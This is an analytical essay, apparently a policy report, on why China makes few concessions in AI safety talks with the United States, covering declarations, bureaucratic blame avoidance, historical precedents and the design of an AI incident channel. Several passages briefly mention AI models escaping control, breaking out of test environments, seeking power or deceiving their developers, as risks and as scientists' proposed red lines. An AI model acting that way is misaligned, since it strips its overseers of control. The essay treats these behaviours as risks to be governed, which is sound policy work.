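China has agreed to stronger language about AI risk in multilateral statements than in those it has published with the United States. In November 2023, it signed the British-organised Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The declaration states that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China.

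On the second day of that summit, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, backed government testing of new models before and after release. China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not join the ministerial statement there, which discussed thresholds for severe risks. In February 2025 it signed the much more general Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

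In March 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI at the United Nations General Assembly. That July, the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and neither of these created inspection rights.

China endorsed a broad call for responsible use of military AI at a conference in The Hague in 2023, but declined to endorse a more detailed "blueprint for action" at a second conference in Seoul the following year. It also has not joined an American declaration on military AI. At a third conference, held in Spain in February 2026, both China and the United States declined to sign that conference's declaration.

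China has said since 2018 that it supports banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it has defined them narrowly. Its definition covers only weapons that leave humans no way to intervene or stop them once they are running. Few armies would build such a weapon, so the ban would have little effect on weapons that anyone is likely to deploy.

China generally signs principles and avoids texts that specify what governments must do. The United States has behaved similarly since 2025, so factors peculiar to Beijing cannot fully explain the pattern. China also cares about which countries take part. When a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

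Her answer came almost directly from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It opposes dividing countries by ideology and obstructing other countries' AI development. It also calls for AI to remain under human control and for governments to test and assess systems according to risk. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

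These proposals have substance, since China already regulates its own companies quite heavily. Chinese standards experts published a technical framework under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance in 2024 and updated it in 2025. The framework discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, so an American negotiator who raises either subject is using ideas that Chinese officials have already approved. But Beijing can change or ignore its rules for Chinese companies without telling anyone abroad. A promise to Washington would be harder to abandon quietly, especially if Americans could check whether China was keeping it.

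### What scientists have agreed unofficially

Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, brings together Western and Chinese researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers.

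In Venice that September, the group called for countries to agree on how to prepare for AI emergencies, for developers to show that their models were safe, and for research into how to verify those claims. This proposal, made two years before the Washington summit, was a more ambitious version of the incident channel that included limits and checks.

The scientists could agree to these things partly because they were not committing anybody. Neither Yao nor Bengio can promise that a Chinese or American company will stop training a model. But the Chinese participants are not entirely independent of the state, since many work at public universities and some advise the government. A group meeting in Beijing would probably not have published the red lines if the Chinese government had strongly objected to them. The statements are therefore weak evidence of what the government might tolerate, but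 they are not evidence of what it would sign.

Unofficial meetings can also test ideas that are too sensitive for diplomats. Brookings and Tsinghua University have held talks on AI and national security since 2019, including on what the two sides mean by basic military terms. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered an October 2026 discussion at Brookings about practical next steps for the official dialogue. Beijing risks little by publicizing such ideas in state-run media, and officials can see how people react before anyone has to propose them in negotiations.

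## How career incentives could limit concessions on AI safety

An idea from a scientists' meeting can become a Chinese concession only if an official takes it up, and the official may have more to lose from it than China does. For example, someone in Beijing might think China should promise to tell Washington within 24 hours whenever a Chinese AI model escapes its developer's control. There is no public sign that China has considered such an offer, so the route it would take, described below, is reconstructed from how Chinese ministries usually work.

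### From an idea to an offer

A mid-level official, perhaps in the foreign ministry's arms control department or at the Cyberspace Administration, has to write the proposal. He has to argue that Chinese AI models could escape control and that China should tell the United States quickly if one does. If the leadership dislikes the idea, he will be known as the official who suggested giving bad news about China to its main rival, whereas nobody will know if he never writes the proposal.

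The draft then goes to the other agencies it affects for *huiqian*, or countersigning. State security officials will ask what an accident report would reveal, and the industry ministry will ask how it would affect Chinese companies. These are fair questions, but fear of blame tempts officials to reject the draft. An official who approves a bad agreement can be blamed because his signature is on the file, but one who blocks a good agreement will probably never hear of it again. Ministries of the same rank can't give each other orders, so one reluctant agency can hold up a draft for months.

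Proposals that survive go to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission or to Xi. Xi has no boss, so career fears matter least at this stage. But he sees only the proposals that officials below him were willing to sign. He might have accepted the 24-hour promise if anyone had sent it to him.

A Chinese negotiator may not make an offer even if his superiors have approved it. He may have permission to make it only if the Americans press for it. If he withholds it and reports that he held firm, his superiors are unlikely to complain.

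The Americans see no offer in any of these cases, just as they would see none if Xi had read the proposal and rejected it on its merits.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An official thinks his proposal has a 90 per cent chance of going well, which would bring him a little credit, worth 1. He sees a 10 per cent chance that it goes badly and he takes the blame, which would cost him 15. On average he can expect:

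0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6

Silence scores 0, so he stays silent, although he is fairly sure the proposal would work.

Now suppose he has leader's cover, meaning visible approval by the top leader that protects an official from blame for an agreement. If that cuts his loss to 3, the sum becomes:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6

The proposal is as likely to fail as before, but the official now has a reason to make it. With these odds, he will make it whenever the possible loss is below 9.

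The problem grows when several people have to agree. If four officials must sign and each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the draft gets through about 41 per cent of the time. If cover raises each chance to 95 per cent, that rises to about 81 per cent. These figures hold only if the officials decide independently. In practice they watch each other, so an early objection or endorsement could sway the rest.

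The result depends heavily on the assumed 10 per cent chance of severe punishment. The true chance may be much lower, because China has removed few senior diplomats for disciplinary reasons since the Cultural Revolution. At 2 per cent, with the loss still at 15, the expected value is +0.68 and the official needs no cover. The assumption of a small gain is easier to defend, since treaty work seems to do little for a Chinese diplomat's promotion. However, officials act on the danger they perceive, and the recent purges have probably made it seem larger.

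Officials can also be punished for staying silent. Suppose an official hides an accident, with a 20 per cent chance that his superiors find out and a loss of 10 if they do. Hiding it then has an expected value of −2, which is worse than the −0.6 for speaking up without protection. China's leaders can therefore encourage reporting by punishing concealment as well as by protecting people who report. They punished concealment in April 2003, when they removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing over the SARS cover-up.

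### What Xi has approved so far

Xi has given officials some political cover for talking to Americans about AI, since an official who wants another meeting can quote his public remarks. At the White House in September 2026, he said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen that November, he called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

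Neither remark covers an official who wants to tell Americans about a Chinese accident. The understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent described offers even less protection. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it, so a Chinese officer who acted on it would have no published text to show his superiors.

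Chinese ministries routinely credit the two presidents for their contacts with Americans. The commerce ministry described the trade talks that included the first AI dialogue as "guided by the important consensus" of the leaders, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The defence ministry used similar words about a November meeting on crisis communication, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The phrase links the meeting to Xi, but it is too routine to show how much protection any official has.

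### Which concessions expose officials most

Nobody has measured how much each kind of concession frightens Chinese officials, so the ranking below is a judgement. It goes from the least to the most dangerous for someone who proposes the concession without political protection. The last column shows the danger that would remain after Xi approved it.

| Concession | Who could take the blame | Danger after Xi's approval |
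|---|---|---|
| Joint principles | The diplomat who agreed the wording | Almost none |
| Incident line | The office that runs it | Low until someone has to use it |
| Prompt notice of an accident | Engineers, company managers, regulators and the duty officer | High, every time |
| Sharing test results | Testers and the people who clear the documents | Moderate, since a result may reveal a secret |
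| Admitting a Chinese system's failure | The developer and the officials who supervised it | High |
| Outside inspection | Whoever proposed letting foreigners in, and the host site | Fairly low if the rules are clear |
| Limits on training | Whoever proposed slowing China down | Low for diplomats, higher for officials with growth targets |

Xi can order joint principles, a hotline for incidents, inspections or limits on AI training. The last two would be the largest concessions for China and he may never want them, but if he did, officials would be obeying an instruction. China already accepts foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and a plant manager who hosts them is following a set procedure rather than volunteering a concession. Training limits would be harder to enforce than to announce, though relatively few companies have enough computing power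 to train the largest models.

Prompt notice is different because it depends on people Xi has never met. An engineer who notices something strange has to tell a manager, who has to tell a regulator, who has to persuade someone to contact the Americans, all before they know the cause. In an interview with VOA, Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the engineer may not know which has happened. If he reports an escaped model and the cause turns out to be an ordinary hacker, he has embarrassed his company and perhaps his country for nothing.

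China has tried to solve this problem in public health. After SARS, it built an online system through which hospitals could report dangerous infections directly to the national authorities. When Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the system failed to give Beijing the early warning it was meant to. The city's mayor said on television in January that a local government could release such information only with authorisation. He may have been trying to blame his superiors, but he presented waiting for permission as normal.

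Sharing test results and admitting failures fall between these cases. Xi can order a laboratory to hand over a report, but he can't easily tell whether the laboratory ran its hardest tests or wrote down everything it found.

### Unanswered phones in 2001 and 2023

The plane collision of 1 April 2001 killed the Chinese pilot. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but for hours he could not reach anyone in authority. A foreign ministry official met him that evening. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, later complained that it was hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone when very difficult issues arose.

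Fear of blame explains this silence quite well, since an officer who took the call might have said something that the leadership contradicted an hour later. But it was also a Sunday, and Beijing needed time to find out what had happened and decide on a position. Until then, even an official who didn't fear blame would have had no instructions and nothing useful to say.

The silence in 2023 had a different cause. It was a government decision, which China's defence ministry publicly defended. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and the ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing had already cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan the previous August.

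Xi and Biden agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, and senior officers were talking again within weeks. The Chinese officers needed Xi's permission, but it is impossible to tell whether they had also been afraid to talk, because his permission would have removed that fear too.

The two cases suggest that an AI incident line could fail in different ways. Nobody might have authority to speak during the first hours, as in 2001, or the leadership might decide that silence is useful, as in 2023. Protecting duty officers from blame would help only with the first problem.

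### Arms control with and without political approval

American and Chinese officials held arms-control talks in November 2023, their first in nearly five years. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry announced that it was suspending discussion of another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had only just begun, and the diplomats had made no publicly known concessions. Beijing was using the talks to punish Washington, and officials' career incentives aren't needed to explain that decision.

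Two months later, China gave the United States advance notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. That is encouraging for an AI warning system because arms-control talks were suspended at the time. But a planned missile test is easy to announce, since the leadership had approved it, the time was known, and nothing had gone wrong. In November 2026, Xi, Trump and Putin promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), so Chinese officials again have some political backing for discussing the subject.

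China has also accepted real limits. *Social States* (2008), by Alastair Iain Johnston, examines Chinese diplomats who came to favour cooperation between 1980 and 2000. China had few arms-control specialists at the start of that period, but as its diplomats took part in negotiations, the government built up offices and expertise to support them. Johnston finds the clearest change of mind among those who dealt with the ASEAN Regional Forum, a group that discusses security in Asia.

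The harder concession was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. China had carried out far fewer nuclear tests than the United States and gave up the chance to catch up. Johnston argues that material rewards don't explain the decision well, and gives more weight to China's wish not to be seen as blocking the treaty. China bargained hard over inspections. The final text requires at least 30 of the treaty organisation's 51 council members to approve an on-site inspection. China and the United States have both signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it.

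These officials could favour cooperation without ending their careers. Their leaders wanted to repair China's reputation after the killings of 1989 and relied on experts for a subject few politicians understood. Officials today work under stricter controls on contact with foreigners. Johnston's study shows that career incentives have not always prevented concessions, but they may prevent them now.

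### Xie Zhenhua's two experiences of blame

Xie Zhenhua is the best example of a Chinese negotiator who made agreements with Americans with a leader's political protection. He had earlier lost a job over an accident. In November 2005, an explosion at a chemical plant in Jilin sent benzene down the Songhua River toward Harbin and Russia, and officials hid the pollution for days. Xie, who ran the national environmental agency, resigned that December after the government said the agency had underestimated the damage. About a year later, he became a deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body, and went on to lead China's climate negotiations.

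At the Durban conference in 2011, Xie angrily asked what right rich countries had to lecture China, but he also got on well with his American counterparts, Todd Stern and later John Kerry. In November 2014, Xi and President Obama jointly announced that China would aim for its carbon emissions to peak around 2030. Because Xi had announced the target himself, nobody in Beijing could easily accuse Xie of having conceded too much. Xie later helped negotiate the Paris Agreement, and in 2021 Beijing brought him back at 71 as special envoy.

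Xie's protection had limits. Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, regardless of Xie's views on the talks. In July 2023, while Kerry was in Beijing, Xi told officials that China would decide its own path to its climate goals without outside influence. Xie and Kerry still agreed on a joint statement that November, shortly before Xie retired.

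The climate case partly supports the worked example. An experienced official made offers the leader had already approved, and he kept his career. But by 2014 air pollution had also become a serious domestic problem, and China was selling solar panels to the world, so a promise to limit emissions suited its own plans. The target was also many years away, whereas a prompt report of an AI accident would cause embarrassment the same day, much as the Songhua spill did.

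### What happened to people who worked on AI and disarmament

Several of China's disarmament ambassadors have gone on to senior posts, which suggests that working on security agreements with foreigners does not necessarily ruin a career. Sha Zukang led China's delegation in the test-ban negotiations, then headed the foreign ministry's arms control department and became an under-secretary-general of the United Nations. He was also famously blunt, and once told the United States in a BBC interview to "shut up" about Chinese military spending. Fu Cong, another former disarmament ambassador, became ambassador to the European Union in 2022 and China's permanent representative to the United Nations in New York in 2024.

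Li Song presented China's position paper on military AI at a weapons conference in Geneva in December 2021. He later became China's representative to the international organisations in Vienna, including the nuclear agency. His successor as disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, left the post in August 2026, when Li Chijiang replaced him. As usual, Xinhua's notice included neither a reason for the change nor Shen's next job.

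These careers suggest that disarmament work isn't itself dangerous for diplomats. They don't show that making concessions is safe, because most of these ambassadors spent their time defending Chinese positions. Li Song, for example, became known for attacking the plan by Australia, Britain and the United States to build nuclear-powered submarines for Australia.

Fewer careers can be tracked among officials who handle AI. Wu Zhaohui represented China at the 2023 Bletchley summit, where it signed the declaration. Soon afterwards he became a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a job of similar rank, so signing evidently did not end his career.

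Yu Xiaohui's promotion is more striking. On 20 September 2026, the government named him vice minister of industry and information technology, according to Xinhua. The notice did not describe his background, but a Yu Xiaohui had been running the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry. At a forum in March 2026, the CAICT head told AI companies to strengthen the security of large models and agents, according to a short report, *Yu Xiaohui, Dean of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology* (2026). They are very likely the same man, since the name, field and ministry all match.

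Yu is a technical specialist. An older biography published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists him as chief engineer of a research academy under the ministry, with more than 23 years in the field. It also says he led the Chinese experts in a smart-cities project with the European Union. His career shows that someone can warn publicly about AI security, work with Europeans and still reach vice-minister. But warning Chinese companies at a Chinese forum is much safer than reporting one of their failures to Washington, and there is no evidence that Yu ever proposed such a report.

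The same notice replaced Niu Yibing as a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration, again without giving a reason. Neither appointment shows whether the leadership wants more cooperation on AI safety.

### Other reasons for China to refuse

China may refuse concessions because they would be bad for China. The United States leads in advanced AI, and a limit on training could preserve that lead. The former American official Chris McGuire told a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. If national interest is the main obstacle, we would expect two things that the career explanation doesn't predict: Beijing would reject limits even in private talks that Xi has taken charge of, and it would become more interested in limits if China took the lead.

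This explanation fits the absence of training limits better than fear does, because a Chinese official can hardly withhold a concession that neither president is asking for. Trump doesn't seem to want training limits either. Before the September summit, he said of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times.

Officials could also stay silent to protect secrets rather than out of fear for their careers, but they would then withhold different information. A government worried about secrets would likely share embarrassing failures that reveal little and guard impressive results that reveal a lot. An official afraid for his career would likely share the impressive results and hide the failures. One good test is whether officials will discuss the failures of models that Chinese companies have released for anyone to download.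 Foreigners can already examine those models, so secrecy would be a weak explanation for a refusal.

Chinese security officials worry about what foreigners could learn. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September 2026 that AI tools could help foreign intelligence agencies collect state data and trade secrets, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. In Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration accuses some countries of publishing misleading test reports to discredit other countries' models. An agency that suspects foreigners would use test results against China in this way has a reason to withhold its own results, even if nobody there fears for their job.

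Resentment of American chip controls should lead Beijing to cancel meetings after new restrictions and make offers after relief, whoever is negotiating. The evidence from November 2026 is mixed, since Beijing objected to Washington's new restrictions but Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety three days later. Bessent is also an awkward partner in the AI dialogue because his Treasury Department helped write the new rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip restrictions could test the limits of the improved relationship.

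Distrust of American promises is harder to separate from career fear because both make officials want the other side to go first. But a distrustful government would be reassured by commitments that survive an election and a penalty if Washington breaks them, while an official worried about blame would care more about Xi's approval and keeping an exchange private. China has some grounds for distrust, since Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement, which Xie had helped negotiate, and did so again after Biden rejoined it. Divisions in Washington can also slow cooperation directly. The Korea Times cites a report that a US–China memorandum on preventing military accidents was moving slowly because American officials disagreed about it.

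The two governments may also disagree about which AI risks matter. Chen's article is mostly about political control, foreign threats and rivalry, and puts "hostile forces" using AI to shape public opinion near the top. If this disagreement were the obstacle to concessions, China should offer more on those subjects and less on models escaping control, and its domestic rules should reflect the same priorities.

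China and the United States seem to disagree less about loss of control than Chen's article suggests. Wang Lihong warned that advanced models had broken out of test environments and entered real systems, which is close to what American researchers fear. The two sides differ more about the remedy. In September, a reporter pointed out to the foreign ministry's spokesman that the incident channel looked more like Washington's narrow approach than the broad rules China prefers. As reported by Sputnik's Chinese service, he did not address the comparison and repeated China's usual preference for the United Nations. But China had agreed to the narrow channel, so that preference evidently isn't absolute.

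Several of these explanations can be true at once, and they fit different concessions. Strategic advantage explains the refusal to accept training limits, even without career incentives. Secrecy and distrust probably explain much of the reluctance to share test results. The case for fear of blame is strongest for prompt notice of incidents and admissions of failure, which require a junior official to speak before his superiors have decided what they think. That case rests mainly on reasoning and on precedents from outside AI, because neither government has reported using the incident channel.

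### How to make an honest report less dangerous

An incident channel would be safer for officials to use if reporting were mandatory. The governments could agree on a short list of events, such as the break-ins by AI agents that Paul Triolo described, and require notice within a fixed time. Reporting would then become less risky for an official than staying silent, because he would be following a rule that Xi approved and would have to explain any failure to report.

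Christopher LaRoche argues in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, described by EconoTimes, that without such a list, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. This risk gives an official another reason to hesitate before reporting honestly, because his report might start a crisis.

Technical staff could send the first message on a fixed form giving the time, the systems affected and whether the event was still going on, without saying who was at fault. Diplomats could discuss responsibility later. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to create a similar system, with Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in each capital to exchange notices about missile launches and other events. China has had an agreement with Russia on missile-launch notices since 2009, so the practice would not be new to Beijing.

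Frequent use would help too. If each side sent a message every month, even to say it had nothing to report, sending one would stop looking like a confession. If both sides gave notice, a Chinese official could also tell his superiors that he had obtained as much information as he gave. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information. A few months of routine exchanges would show each government whether the other could keep a report confidential.

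Notices of AI accidents should be kept from the public, but not from the sender's own government. Speaking privately with an American engineer would be as risky for a Chinese engineer as a private dinner is for a diplomat. It would be safer to send a message that his superiors had already cleared. Because clearance takes time, they would need to approve a standard form before any accident happened, and the duty officer would then fill in the facts.

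If the US administration kept a Chinese report of an AI accident secret, members of Congress who found out might accuse it of protecting Beijing, and a leak would frighten the Chinese officials who had sent the report. The two governments could reduce these risks by agreeing in advance which committees would receive confidential briefings and when the public would be told. They would also need an exception for accidents that put people in immediate danger, since a hospital under attack, for example, could not wait for them to agree on a public statement.
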